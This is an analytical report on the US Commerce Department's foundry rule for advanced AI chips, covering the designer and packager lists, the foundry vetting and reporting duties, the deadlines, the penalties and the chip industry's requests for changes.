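The regulation lists factors for the committee to consider but gives no formula for weighing them. The factors include the applicant's past end uses, its compliance with US export controls, its capacity to meet the duties that come with a listing, its ability to guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources, and its relationships with US and foreign companies. The committee also considers whether to inspect the company's premises before approving it. Finally, it considers how good the export controls in the applicant's home country are and whether that country supports the international arrangements that coordinate them, so weak controls at home put even an excellent company at a disadvantage.

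BIS adds that these are only examples of what the committee may consider. No score guarantees admission, and an applicant cannot work out its chances from the text. A refusal creates no new licence requirement, does not make the company ineligible for licences, and leaves it free to apply again. BIS included these assurances so that fear of refusal would not deter companies from applying.

For the two lists, BIS reused the review process and most of the application form from its Validated End-User program, created in 2007. Under that program, the government vets a company, and exporters can then send it specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The program first covered companies in China and later also in India. Under the shared review process, the committee must agree unanimously to admit a company, but a majority can remove one.

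Validated end user status lets a company receive controlled goods, whereas approval as a designer or packager mainly means that a company is believed when it says a chip is not controlled. The safeguards suit the first purpose somewhat better, because an inspector who visits a validated factory can count the machines that arrived under its authorization. A visit to a designer's offices will not reveal a chip's peak performance unless the inspector can also examine the design or test the product.

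Companies can also lose such a status quickly, as the older program shows. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw validated status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory chip factories in China at the end of the year. It said it was closing a loophole, and did not accuse either company of breaking the rules.

### Changing or losing a listing

Listed companies and companies with pending applications must promptly tell the committee about any material change to the information in their applications. BIS treats this information as a continuing statement of fact, so a description that was accurate when filed can become false if the company doesn't update it.

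If an approved company changes its name or comes under new control, it must ask BIS to modify its entry. Requests to correct clerical errors are normally approved. After a change of ownership, the company is reviewed against all the admission factors again, which prevents a buyer from acquiring a trusted company in order to use its status. The text has no provision on whether the company keeps its status while the committee considers the new owner.

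Companies can also ask to leave the list, and must do so if they are dissolved or can no longer follow the rules. BIS will generally agree after reviewing their compliance and their reasons. Their record-keeping duties continue until BIS has amended the list.

The government can revise, suspend or revoke any listing, in whole or in part, and any member of the committee can propose such a change. The section sets no grounds for these changes and doesn't require a warning or hearing. BIS can therefore respond quickly if, say, a packager has miscounted. This is a serious commercial risk for the company's customers, because its attestations could stop clearing the chips of designers that have no status of their own.

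### Authorized designers

Few of the world's chip designers are on a list of 33. BIS dealt with the rest by giving authorized status to whole countries' worth of companies at once. A designer qualifies if it meets three tests:

- its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5;
- it is not located in Macau or a D:5 country and has no ultimate parent with headquarters there;
- it agrees to give its foundry the information that the foundry must report to BIS.

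Until the end of 2026, a designer can have the status without applying to BIS or waiting for its decision. The foundry checks where the designer is headquartered and who owns it, collects a questionnaire, and can then accept the designer's datasheet. BIS said the qualifying places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most existing business could continue without licences.

This is how some chip-designing countries and territories fare:

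| Headquarters | Country group | Can be an authorized designer? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A:5 | Yes |
| Japan | A:5 | Yes |
| India | A:5 | Yes |
| Taiwan | A:6 | Yes, because the rule names it |
| Israel | A:6 | No |
| Singapore | A:6 | No |
| Malaysia | None in Group A | No |

The United States is itself in Group A:1, so an unlisted American start-up qualifies in the same way as a Korean one.

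Taiwan has to be named separately because it is in neither of the qualifying country groups, A:1 and A:5. It does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose membership is the basis of A:1, and BIS puts it in A:6, a group of partners with more limited licensing privileges than those in A:5. The country groups alone would have excluded Taiwan, which is home to TSMC and hundreds of design companies. MediaTek and Realtek are on the approved list, but Novatek, which designs display chips, and Phison, which designs storage controllers, are not. BIS's other reasons for trusting the qualifying places still apply to Taiwan, which has the legal power to control important goods and an incentive to make the system work.

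Israel and Singapore are in the same group as Taiwan but got no such exception. Israel has a large chip design industry, though much of it consists of local offices of American companies such as Nvidia and Intel, which are approved designers (again assuming that a listing covers subsidiaries). An independent Israeli company has to join the approved list or clear its chips by transistor count.

The November 2026 rule made this gap more serious for some countries. According to 이, small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes. BIS has now closed those routes to designers in Singapore and Malaysia. A Singaporean designer with Singaporean owners therefore has to get onto the approved list. It cannot be an authorized designer while it waits, so it has no interim protection.

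Israel's position is less clear. 이 reports that the closure covers all of Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which would include Israel, a D:4 country. But BIS's summary says the closure covers designers in destinations where AI chips need a licence, and when BIS extended that requirement to D:4 in October 2023, it exempted countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, as Israel is. If that exemption survives, Israeli designers can still use the transistor count.

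The ownership test excludes only designers with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, so a German designer with an owner in the United Arab Emirates passes. The preamble is inconsistent about the rest of the test. It says in one place that the designer must not be "located in" a D:5 country, and in another that it must not have its headquarters there. The difference could matter for a Taiwanese company with a design office in Shanghai.

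### The deadline at the end of 2026

BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. Under the January 2025 text, any designer that met the three tests had this status until 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer also needed to have applied for the approved list, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied. By then BIS would, in theory, have decided whether to approve the designer.

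On 7 April 2026, six days before the deadline, BIS extended it to 31 December. BIS said this would give designers more time to apply and give it more time to process the applications. S&P Global (2026) quoted Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at BIS, as saying that designers from allied countries could carry on without worrying that their status would run out after 180 days. Others told S&P Global that the extension was a tacit admission that BIS had fallen behind.

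BIS estimated that the extra time would bring it 75 more requests for advisory opinions and add 20 approved designers. If all 20 joined the original 33, the list would have 53 names. BIS made the two estimates for separate paperwork categories and explained neither, so the difference between them is not a forecast of 55 refusals. Its estimates of the effort involved are not very convincing, since it allowed 38 hours for the 75 requests, or about half an hour each, for a document that must describe a company's ownership and list its advanced chips with their performance.

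For an application filed on the last day, 31 December 2026, the 180 days end on 29 June 2027. If BIS has not approved the designer by then, foundries can no longer rely on its datasheets.

A designer that applies early can lose its authorized status sooner than one that applies late. Suppose a Korean designer applied on 1 March 2026, well before the original deadline. Its 180 days ended on 28 August 2026, but this had no immediate effect, because until 31 December every designer that meets the three tests is authorized, whether or not it has applied. Once the new condition applies, the designer loses its status at once if BIS has not yet approved it, while a competitor that applied on the last day keeps its own for another six months. The same would happen to any other unapproved designer that applied before 4 July 2026. ArentFox Schiff reads the rule the same way, saying that after the deadline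 a designer must have applied "within the past 180 days".

BIS probably did not intend to penalize the companies that applied first. Its April 2026 notice says that applications must arrive by 31 December, "after which time" applicants may be authorized designers for 180 days. That wording suggests a single period for all applicants, from the deadline to 29 June 2027. However, it appears in the notice's summary of dates, and the amendment itself only replaced one date with another. A company that applied early could apply again in December as a precaution, though the rule does not say whether a second application restarts the 180 days.

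The two texts also conflict over companies founded later. Under the January 2025 wording, a designer founded in 2028 could apply then and be authorized for 180 days while it waited. The April 2026 notice seems to end this option on 31 December 2026. Here too, the amended regulation should prevail over the notice, so new companies could still apply after that date.

A designer in a country such as Germany or South Korea can still have its chips cleared by transistor count after its status lapses, provided that the package stays under the limit. The German company with the Emirati owner might not have even that option, because the United Arab Emirates is in D:4 and, since November 2026, the location of a designer's ultimate parent can rule out the transistor-count routes. If BIS is slow to decide on a company like that, or on any designer whose products exceed 30 billion transistors, the presumption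 could stay in place for chips far below the performance thresholds.

The November 2026 rule does not seem to have moved the deadline again. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's outline of the changes includes a new date. Unlisted designers that want to keep authorized status into 2027 should therefore assume they have to apply by 31 December 2026.

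## What companies must attest and report, and the government's case for it

Under the foundry rule, an approved designer has little paperwork once BIS has admitted it, while a foundry that makes chips for authorized designers must investigate them and report on them every quarter. BIS does not vet the foundries themselves. WilmerHale points out that BIS published lists of approved designers and packagers but no list of approved foundries.

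### What a designer must state

Note 1 to 3A090.a sets no format for an approved designer's statement of total processing performance and performance density, so the statement needs no signature, date or named officer. But an ordinary product datasheet may not be enough, because chip companies seldom publish performance density.

The designer must calculate both figures using the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) definitions, which leave little room to understate them. BIS treats the highest rate the manufacturer advertises as the chip's peak rate, even if the chip never runs that fast in use. The designer must also add together the performance of all the processing units on the chip. If a laptop processor's graphics unit contributes 600 and its neural network unit contributes 400, the processor's total processing performance is 1,000.

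An applicant for the list also agrees to keep records and admit US inspectors. The listing rules require it to keep records only of the application, but other parts of the export regulations require companies to keep documents about their exports for five years, so the datasheet should be on file too.

Oddly, none of the applicant's undertakings mentions accurate datasheets. In the text BIS published, the applicant certifies that it will comply with § 748.16, but that section covers joining and leaving the lists and contains nothing about attestations. The duty to tell the truth comes from general export law.

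The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contradicted itself on whether foundries must report on approved designers. In the preamble, BIS writes that foundries must continuously check both approved and authorized designers and report the results. The regulation requires reports only on authorized designers, and exempts any that are also on the approved list. BIS can still impose reporting on a listed company if it becomes concerned about that company.

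An authorized designer supplies the same datasheet and must also give its foundry the information for the quarterly report. BIS has not vetted this designer, so the foundry must vet the designer itself.

### The customer-vetting form

The foundry's main tool is a questionnaire about the designer, with 21 questions in four parts. BIS describes the questions as good practice for knowing one's customer, but warns that they do not cover every check a foundry should make. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 743*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, shows that the questionnaire was still in force in August 2026.

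"Yes" is the worrying answer to every question. Beside each "yes", the foundry has to explain how it resolved the matter.

| Part | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy of the designer | Does it lack a website? Does its phone number have a different country's code from its address? Do public company records contradict what it says about its business? |
| Screening | Does its name or address match an entry on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties? Do its senior managers or lead engineers overlap with a company on that list? |
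| Related companies and other parties | Is any parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country? Is any other party to the transaction located there? |
| General red flags | Is the order too large for a company of this size? Is a freight forwarder named as the final destination? Is the designer paying more than the market price? |

An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag, and the foundry must investigate further before it goes ahead. If it cannot resolve it, it should turn to BIS, as under Red Flag 19.

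A "yes" does not disqualify the designer. The ownership test for authorized status covers only the designer's location and ultimate parent, but the form covers the whole corporate family. A Taiwanese designer with a sales subsidiary in Shenzhen can therefore pass the ownership test and still have a "yes" in the third part of the form. The foundry might resolve that "yes" by confirming that the subsidiary only sells finished products and has no say over orders. BIS does not define what counts as resolved, so the foundry has to judge whether such an explanation is enough.

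Suppose a designer registered in Taipei a year ago orders several thousand wafers. It has a website, a company email domain and a real office, so it passes most of the first part. But company records show five employees, which seems too few for an order that size, and a company in Hong Kong is paying the deposit. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the payment raises questions in both the third and fourth parts. If the designer says the Hong Kong company is a distributor, the foundry can ask for the contract and find out who will receive the chips. If the answers are not credible, the foundry has to stop or go to BIS.

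A better-funded front company would be harder to catch. It could hire sixty people, pay from a Taiwanese bank account and appoint managers with no connection to any restricted company. Some of the questions also produce false alarms. One is whether the website's internet address is in a different region from the company's physical address, which is common among honest companies that rent servers abroad.

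None of the 21 questions is about the chip's performance or transistor count. The form helps a foundry decide whether to believe the customer, but the foundry learns about the chip only from the datasheet.

### The quarterly reports

The foundry sends the completed form to BIS as part of its quarterly report. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the report must also contain:

- the authorized designer's name, address and contact person;
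- a description of each category of chip sold to it during the quarter, including who designed the chip, the product name and the model number if the foundry knows it;
- the quantity sold.

The report does not have to include the chip's performance or transistor count, or the datasheet used to clear it. So an official who reads that a designer bought 40,000 units of a model cannot tell from the required details whether the model is close to the control threshold. BIS would have to ask for the datasheet.

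The regulation is also unclear about which chips a foundry must report. It covers any chip that is in 3A090.a or that Note 1 presumes to be in it. One could argue that a chip no longer fits either description once an authorized designer's datasheet has overcome the presumption. Foundries would then report only actual AI chips, and BIS would not learn about a German start-up's camera processors, for example. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, because it introduced the reports to see what unlisted designers were ordering, and its preamble describes foundry reporting as a condition for these designers to overcome the presumption. A cautious foundry would therefore report every covered logic chip it makes for an authorized designer.

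The preamble and the regulation disagree on some of the dates as well.

| Period covered | Due date in the preamble | Due date in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| First report, to 30 April 2025 | 31 May 2025 | 31 May 2025 |
| 1 May to 31 July | 31 August | 30 August |
| 1 August to 31 October | 30 November | 30 November |
| 1 November to 31 January | 28 February | 2 March (1 March in a leap year) |
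| 1 February to 30 April | 31 May | 30 May |

The regulation gives foundries 30 days after the end of each period to report, while the preamble sets the deadline at the last day of the following month. The first reporting period begins on 31 January 2025 in the preamble and on 15 January in the regulation, a day before the rule took effect. The regulation prevails where the two conflict, but a foundry can satisfy both by using the earlier date. The reporting delay matters more than these differences. BIS may not learn of a chip shipped on 1 August until 30 November, so the reports are better suited to spotting patterns than to stopping shipments.

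### What a packager must count

An approved packager estimates the transistor count by multiplying die area by transistor density, the method BIS gave foundries in 2023, but it has to add up the counts for all the covered logic dies in the package.

Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, and a package contains two logic dies of 120 square millimetres each. Each die counts as 12 billion transistors, for a total of 24 billion, so the packager can attest that the package is below the basic limit of 30 billion. A third identical die would raise the estimate to 36 billion, over the limit. The packager leaves out memory dies and any logic die made with an older process that the presumption does not cover.

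The packager can measure the dies, but it needs the density figure from the foundry. It would not normally have the layout file, which BIS allows companies to use for a more exact count in close cases. A foundry that packages the chip itself has both the density figure and the file.

Foundries and packagers don't have to send BIS regular reports about chips cleared by transistor count, because the quarterly reports cover only authorized designers. BIS therefore set up regular reporting on a start-up in Munich but not on an unlisted designer in Shanghai whose chips ASE had counted. The November 2026 rule indirectly addressed much of this problem, because the closure that 이 reported applies to designers like the one in Shanghai. But an unlisted designer elsewhere that declines to share information with its foundry can still use the count without appearing in a quarterly report.

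### If an attestation is false

False attestations can lead to the loss of a listing. The foundry rule contains no penalties of its own for them, so the other consequences come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations, and from the general enforcement rules in those regulations.

A company that wilfully breaks the export rules commits a crime. The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also impose civil penalties, which in 2025 were capped for each violation at about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $100 million wafer order, the cap would be $200 million. BIS can bar a company from taking part in exports covered by US rules, which could cost a chip company far more than a fine.

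The most direct charge against a designer that lies on its datasheet would probably be that it caused the foundry to ship a controlled chip without a licence. The regulations also prohibit false statements to BIS, including those made through another person. That prohibition clearly covers false information that a foundry passes on in its quarterly report. It applies less clearly if the datasheet stays in the foundry's files, although the regulations also forbid misrepresentation in connection with carrying out an export.

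An honest mistake can lead to a civil penalty, but not to criminal liability, which requires wilfulness. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a US appeals court held that the government could impose civil penalties under an earlier export statute without proving that the exporter knew of the violation. A packager that uses the wrong density figure, or overlooks a die, could therefore face a penalty as well as the loss of its listing.

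Under Note 1, a qualifying datasheet "will overcome the presumption", but the note does not expressly protect a foundry that relied on one in good faith from liability. If the datasheet was false, the chip was a 3A090.a chip all along, and whether the foundry broke the rules depends on whether that shipment needed a licence. Since November 2026, sending such a chip to a genuinely Japanese company in Japan has not normally required a licence, but sending it to a Japanese company with a Chinese parent has.

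In practice, good faith should weigh heavily in a foundry's favor. BIS's penalty guidelines treat a company's lack of awareness, its compliance program and its cooperation as reasons for leniency, and BIS would undermine its own rule if it punished foundries for accepting the evidence it told them to accept. A foundry loses that protection if it had reason for doubt. Under the export regulations, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and the government can infer knowledge from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A foundry that left a "yes" on the vetting form unresolved would have trouble claiming good faith, and BIS would have the form. WilmerHale adds that the new checks apply on top of a foundry's existing duties.

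Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has testified that a chipmaker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US rules, according to a July 2026 letter to him published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter does not mention any distinction between a chipmaker that knew who the customer was and one that the customer had deceived.

Foundries also had reason to wonder whether BIS would enforce the rule. The journalist Alexandra Alper reported in August 2026 that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had added to this uncertainty, because the foundry rule referred to it. That month, the Select Committee on China announced that its chairman, John Moolenaar, had asked Kessler to make clear that the foundry rule remained in effect (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

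Penalties work best against companies that expect to stay in business. Broadcom or ASE would suffer badly if BIS cut it off. A front company set up for one order can dissolve before anyone opens the package, and its owners may be beyond the reach of US courts.

### The government's case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the rule partly as a response to companies that had commented on the earlier controls and asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the thresholds. BIS offered "objective, bright-line rules" that let a foundry determine its own manufacturing process, look up a designer on a list and compare a transistor count with a limit. A general warning to watch for suspicious orders, by contrast, leaves a foundry to decide how much checking is enough, and it may not learn that it guessed wrong until an investigation begins.

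BIS also wanted foundries to do the reporting because it believed this would keep the burden small and put it on the companies best placed to notice diversion. Many companies design chips, but only a few foundries can make one powerful enough for 3A090.a. Those foundries already have the customer records and can report on all the designers and packagers. If each designer and packager reported separately, the government would receive many small filings from companies it knew little about.

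The argument for the packager's count is that the company assembling the package handles every die that goes into it. BIS writes that a foundry that does its own packaging will "know definitively" whether the product is over the transistor limit, and it expresses similar confidence in packagers that the government has vetted.

BIS trusts approved designers because of their compliance record. They also have a lot to lose, since a single false datasheet from a company like Nvidia or Qualcomm would put at risk its access to foundries, its licences and its other dealings with the US government. BIS does not spell out this second reason, but it supports relying on big, established companies.

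BIS sees almost all logic chips made with recent processes as harmless. Without the lists, nobody could overcome the presumption, and foundries would have to seek licences even for phone processors and network switches. The lists let BIS apply the presumption broadly to unknown customers without stopping the rest of the industry. For authorized designers, BIS relies on the quarterly reports and on governments that share its interest in preventing diversion.

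This is a good answer to the failure that prompted the rule, because a customer can no longer clear a chip merely by telling the foundry that it is harmless, and a Chinese designer gains nothing by supplying a more convincing datasheet. The case for authorized designers is weaker, because BIS infers their honesty from their nationality and relies on the foundry to find the dishonest ones. The argument about access is also limited, because a packager can see how many dies it is assembling but not how fast they calculate.

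### What BIS expected it to cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security allows 29.4 minutes for a licence application, so the 375 extra applications it expected each year would take about 184 hours. It expected another 1,704 submissions under the changes to licence exceptions and the new reporting requirements, taking 385 hours in total. That is about 13.6 minutes per submission:

385 × 60 ÷ 1,704 ≈ 13.6

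Together, the two estimates come to roughly 570 hours, less than a third of one person's working year, for all the companies affected.

Some of the 1,704 submissions go to other companies rather than to BIS, so some may be simple datasheets that take a few minutes to send. BIS doesn't break the number down. But the category also includes vetting forms with 21 questions, and applications that describe a company's ownership and its advanced chips. Nobody could investigate a new customer's owners, managers and finances in 13.6 minutes, so the figure is plausible only for filling in the form afterwards.

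Even if the estimate were far too low, the paperwork would not be expensive by the industry's standards. If each of the 1,704 submissions took four hours, the total would be 6,816 hours, or between three and four people working full time. TSMC alone had revenue of about $90 billion in 2024. BIS did not estimate the larger costs, which include orders delayed while a foundry makes inquiries, customers that go elsewhere, and changes to a product to keep it below a transistor limit. It issued the rule without first proposing it, which the export statute allows, and concluded that it therefore did not have to analyze the effect on small businesses. It accepted comments until 14 March 2025, six weeks after companies had to comply. The industry objected to both the cost and the timing.

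### Regulating through other companies

Political scientists call companies in the foundry's position regulatory intermediaries. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target whose behavior the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary between them. Accounting firms that audit public companies are intermediaries, for example. Regulators use intermediaries because they have something the regulators lack, such as technical knowledge or daily contact with the target.

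A packager fits the description of an intermediary well, because it sees the product on behalf of BIS, which wants to control what designers do with advanced chips. The foundry is an intermediary when it vets an authorized designer, but it is also a target of the rules, because it breaks the law if it ships a controlled chip without a required licence. An approved designer certifies its own product, as Nvidia does when it attests to the performance of an Nvidia chip, so it is not an intermediary. BIS relies on having vetted the company beforehand.

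The foundry rule divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Set the performance thresholds, node and transistor limits | BIS |
| Vet companies for the two lists | BIS and other US agencies |
| Check who owns and runs an authorized designer | Foundry |
| Calculate a chip's performance | Designer |
| Count transistors | Foundry or approved packager |
| Decide whether a suspicious answer has an innocent explanation | Foundry, with BIS able to review it later |
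| Decide licence applications for uncleared chips | BIS |
| Inspect companies, remove them from the lists and impose civil penalties | BIS, with other agencies deciding on removals |

Work moved in both directions between BIS and companies. Foundries already had to classify the chips they shipped, and the lists relieve them of some of that responsibility. BIS took on the new job of vetting designers and packagers. It handed companies the routine investigation of customers it had not vetted, and those companies earn money from the customers they investigate.

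Abbott and colleagues warn that a target can capture an intermediary, much as an industry can capture its regulator. The danger is greatest when the target chooses and pays the intermediary. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard,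 and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

A designer with no status of its own is in much the same position as a factory under Gujarat's ordinary system. It chooses and pays one of the approved packagers, and it needs a number below a fixed limit. A packager that refuses to attest loses the order, perhaps to a less strict competitor. A foundry faces a similar temptation when an authorized designer places a large order but gives a doubtful explanation.

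The comparison is inexact because Gujarat's auditors made their living from audits, while ASE earns its money by packaging chips, and its approved status is worth more than most individual orders. A transistor count is also harder to falsify than a pollution reading, because the dies stay in the package and anyone who opens it can measure them. These differences give a large packager good reason to be honest, but they are less reassuring for a small company that depends on one or two customers.

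BIS adopted neither random assignment nor central payment, and it would struggle to impose either on a commercial supply chain. Repeat measurements are more practical. Listed companies that applied under the rule have agreed to admit US officials, who could open a sample of packages to compare the dies with the packager's count, and test chips against approved designers' datasheets. The rule permits such checks but sets no schedule for them, and it does not require anyone to measure a chip again after a company has cleared it.

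## The chip industry's case for a narrower rule

The chip industry's broadest complaint is that the foundry rule, which is meant to identify AI accelerators, also covers ordinary chips. The processor in Apple's iPhone 7, released in 2016, was made on a 16-nanometer process and has 3.3 billion transistors, about a sixteenth as many as Nvidia's A100. If an unlisted company ordered the same chip today, the foundry would have to presume it was a data center AI chip until it had evidence otherwise.

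The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, filed its comments on 14 March 2025, the deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received about 15 comments in all. SIA (2025) called export controls necessary for national security. It asked BIS to exempt some low-risk chips and to change how companies count transistors and who can be on the lists, but did not ask it to withdraw the rule.

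SIA also worried more broadly that US controls lead foreign customers to design American chips out of their products. About 70 per cent of the US industry's revenue comes from customers overseas. This argument is weaker against the foundry rule than against some other controls, because the rule binds TSMC and Samsung as well as American foundries. But a Chinese designer can still turn to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which makes chips at 14 nanometers and below and is already under US sanctions.

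The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has amended the rule twice since then. In April 2026 it changed only the deadline for authorized designers and granted none of SIA's requests. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule doesn't mention the requests either, and it describes a change in the opposite direction that leaves some designers with fewer routes. SIA had also asked BIS to answer technical questions quickly in FAQs, its informal published guidance. An FAQ could clarify whether a listing covers a subsidiary, but BIS would have to amend Note 1 to create an exemption. Companies can comment on the November changes until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

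### Small chips

SIA's first request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that such chips are far below the 50 billion specified in Red Flag 19 and are unlikely to be used for training AI, which it considered the main security concern. Under the January 2025 text, an unlisted designer could already clear a small chip by transistor count, but it needed the same evidence for a chip with 3 billion transistors as for one with 29 billion. An exemption would let the designer use any packager for chips with fewer than 10 billion.

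BIS's best reply is that a small die can end up in a large package, as it said when it found Red Flag 19 inadequate. If a designer divided Nvidia's L4 into four equal dies, each would have 9 billion transistors and a total processing performance of about 484, so each would be exempt. A packager that put all four in one package would have the equivalent of a whole L4, which 3A090.a covers.

SIA did not specify whether the exemption's limit applies to the die or to the finished package. A limit on the die would reopen the gap that BIS was trying to close. A limit on the package would be much safer, but someone would still have to vouch for its contents, which is the job BIS gave to approved packagers.

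SIA offered a compromise that would partly solve this. If BIS was worried about small chips with high-bandwidth memory, it could restrict the exemption to chips that have neither that memory nor an equivalent, such as a die-to-die connection. The exemption would then exclude dies designed to work as one chip. BIS would need to define the connection carefully, because dies can also exchange data through the ordinary high-speed ports found on many network chips.

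Even so, the exemption would not cover the most advanced phone processors. The XRING O1, which the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced in 2025, has 19 billion transistors.

An exemption for small chips would help the industry more now than when SIA proposed it. Some designers lost the transistor-count routes in November 2026, even for tiny chips, and The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC would halt some jobs at 16 nanometers and below unless customers got US licences. But BIS is probably less willing to grant the exemption now. It narrowed the routes to gain oversight of how companies from certain countries use advanced foundries abroad, and an exemption would give up part of that oversight.

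### Prototypes and test chips

A designer usually wants a few samples of a chip before ordering it in volume. To save money, several designers can share one wafer, each using a small area of it. The industry calls these multi-project wafers, and a production run of them a shuttle. SIA says that a batch typically yields a few hundred dies of each design, which the foundry usually ships unpackaged. The lack of packaging makes the transistor-count routes awkward, since both require the foundry or an approved packager to package the chip.

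SIA asked BIS to exempt these prototypes or, failing that, to accept the foundry's word that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It argued that the transistor count of each die is fixed once the foundry has cut up the wafer, so there is little risk of a more powerful chip later. This argument is weak because the customer can still choose how many dies to put in a package. The small quantities are a better reason for an exemption. SIA suggested that if BIS still wanted some control, it could let each customer receive up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per shuttle without using an approved packager.

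Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, has a total processing performance of about 15,800. If all 600 dies secretly matched it, their combined performance would be about 9.5 million. BIS now requires a licence for chips going to a data center that serves Chinese companies when their combined performance reaches 12 million, so one shuttle would not supply what BIS considers a significant amount of computing power. Two shuttles would supply that much, and SIA proposed no limit on how many a customer could join. A buyer with several front companies could also claim several allowances.

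SIA's alternative limit of 10 wafers could be much looser than its limit on dies. A standard wafer holds roughly 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, so 10 wafers hold about 6,400. If ten customers share the wafers equally, each gets about 640 dies, which is close to the die limit. But a customer that takes most of the space gets several thousand. An annual cap on dies alone would serve honest designers nearly as well and be harder to abuse.

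SIA made a separate request for the test chips a foundry makes to check its own manufacturing process. The foundry may send these chips to an approved packager, but they return to the foundry and never go to a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could grant this request at little risk, and the rule may already allow part of what SIA asked for. BIS describes front-end fabricators as manufacturers of chips "designed by another party", which does not fit a foundry making its own test chip. TSMC might also qualify as an authorized designer and write the chip's datasheet itself, though from 2027 it would first have to apply to join the approved list.

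The packager's position is less certain because it must also apply the presumption when it returns the test chips. SIA's proposed wording would remove this uncertainty, but it would apply wherever the foundry is. It would therefore also lift the presumption when a packager in Taiwan returns test chips to a Chinese foundry, although other controls might still block the shipment.

### Attesting to a package that does not exist

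SIA's strongest practical objection concerns the order of events when an unlisted designer's dies go from a foundry to an approved packager:

1. The foundry finishes a wafer. Sending it to the packager is an export or a transfer, so the foundry has to overcome the presumption before the wafer leaves.
2. The foundry cannot rely on the designer's datasheet, so it asks the packager to attest to the transistor count of the finished package.
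3. The packager has no dies to examine yet. It has the package design, and it needs technical details from the foundry.
4. The packager attests to what it plans to build, and the foundry ships the wafer.
5. The packager assembles the chip. The presumption applies again when it ships the finished product, and by then it can check the contents.

SIA called it "impossible" for a packager to give an accurate attestation before examining the finished chip, and asked BIS to drop the requirement when a foundry ships to an approved packager. SIA's claim overstates the difficulty, because the rule requires an estimate, which a packager can calculate from the planned number and size of the dies. BIS also expected foundries and packagers to share information. But the packager cannot know in advance whether the customer will follow the plan.

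BIS would also give up less than it might seem by dropping the first attestation, because the dies would go to a company the government has vetted, and that company would still have to count the transistors before clearing the finished chip.

One advantage of the early attestation is that the foundry can still keep the wafer if the packager learns that the package will have too many transistors. Suppose the plan shows two dies of 12 billion transistors each, and the customer asks for a third after the wafer has shipped. The packager can no longer attest that the total is under 30 billion, but the dies have already left the foundry, and the customer may want them sent to a different packager. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China has also raised concerns about unpackaged dies, telling BIS that its May 2025 announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule had left it unclear when foundries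 such as TSMC could export them.

BIS could ask for a provisional attestation before the wafer ships and a final one after assembly, so that each reflects what the packager knows at that point. It has not done so, but the November 2026 rule reduces the problem by removing the worldwide licence requirement. TSMC can now normally send an uncleared die to ASE in Taiwan without a licence, so the attestation isn't needed until ASE ships the finished chip. If the approved packager is in Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, TSMC generally still needs either a licence or the attestation before it ships the die.

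SIA also wanted BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. These do no computing, but designers add them so that etching and polishing work evenly across the die, which reduces defects. SIA is right that Note 1 does not mention them, but they do not affect the usual estimate under Note 2, which is based on die area and transistor density. The request would matter mainly for a company that counts transistors from the layout file because its chip is close to the limit.

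### Subsidiaries and testing firms

BIS had not said whether a listing covers a company's subsidiaries, so SIA asked it to include the wholly owned subsidiaries of listed US companies, wherever they are located. SIA argued that the US parent is ultimately responsible for its subsidiaries' checks. It also argued that if a US packager's foreign plants could not clear chips, foreign competitors would take the work and national security would not benefit.

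SIA was inconsistent about which companies the change should cover. The heading of its request covers only US companies, which would help 5 of the 24 approved packagers. The detailed request covers all subsidiaries of approved packagers and drops the full-ownership condition, so it would include a subsidiary with a Chinese minority shareholder. If BIS refused, SIA wanted a listed parent to be able to attest for its packaging plants in D:5 countries.

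That last proposal would help plants like Amkor's in Shanghai. BIS has good reason to hesitate, because local officials can pressure an American-owned plant and its staff as well as a Chinese company. But Amkor has much more to lose from a false count than a local firm would, and Note 1 doesn't limit where approved packagers can be located. BIS could approve individual sites, as it does in the Validated End-User program.

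SIA also asked BIS to make one part of the rule stricter. BIS defines a packager as a company that assembles, packages and tests chips, but the eligibility section accepts companies that have only tested them. SIA wanted to limit future listings to companies that design or package chips, because a firm that only tests them cannot verify the transistor count.

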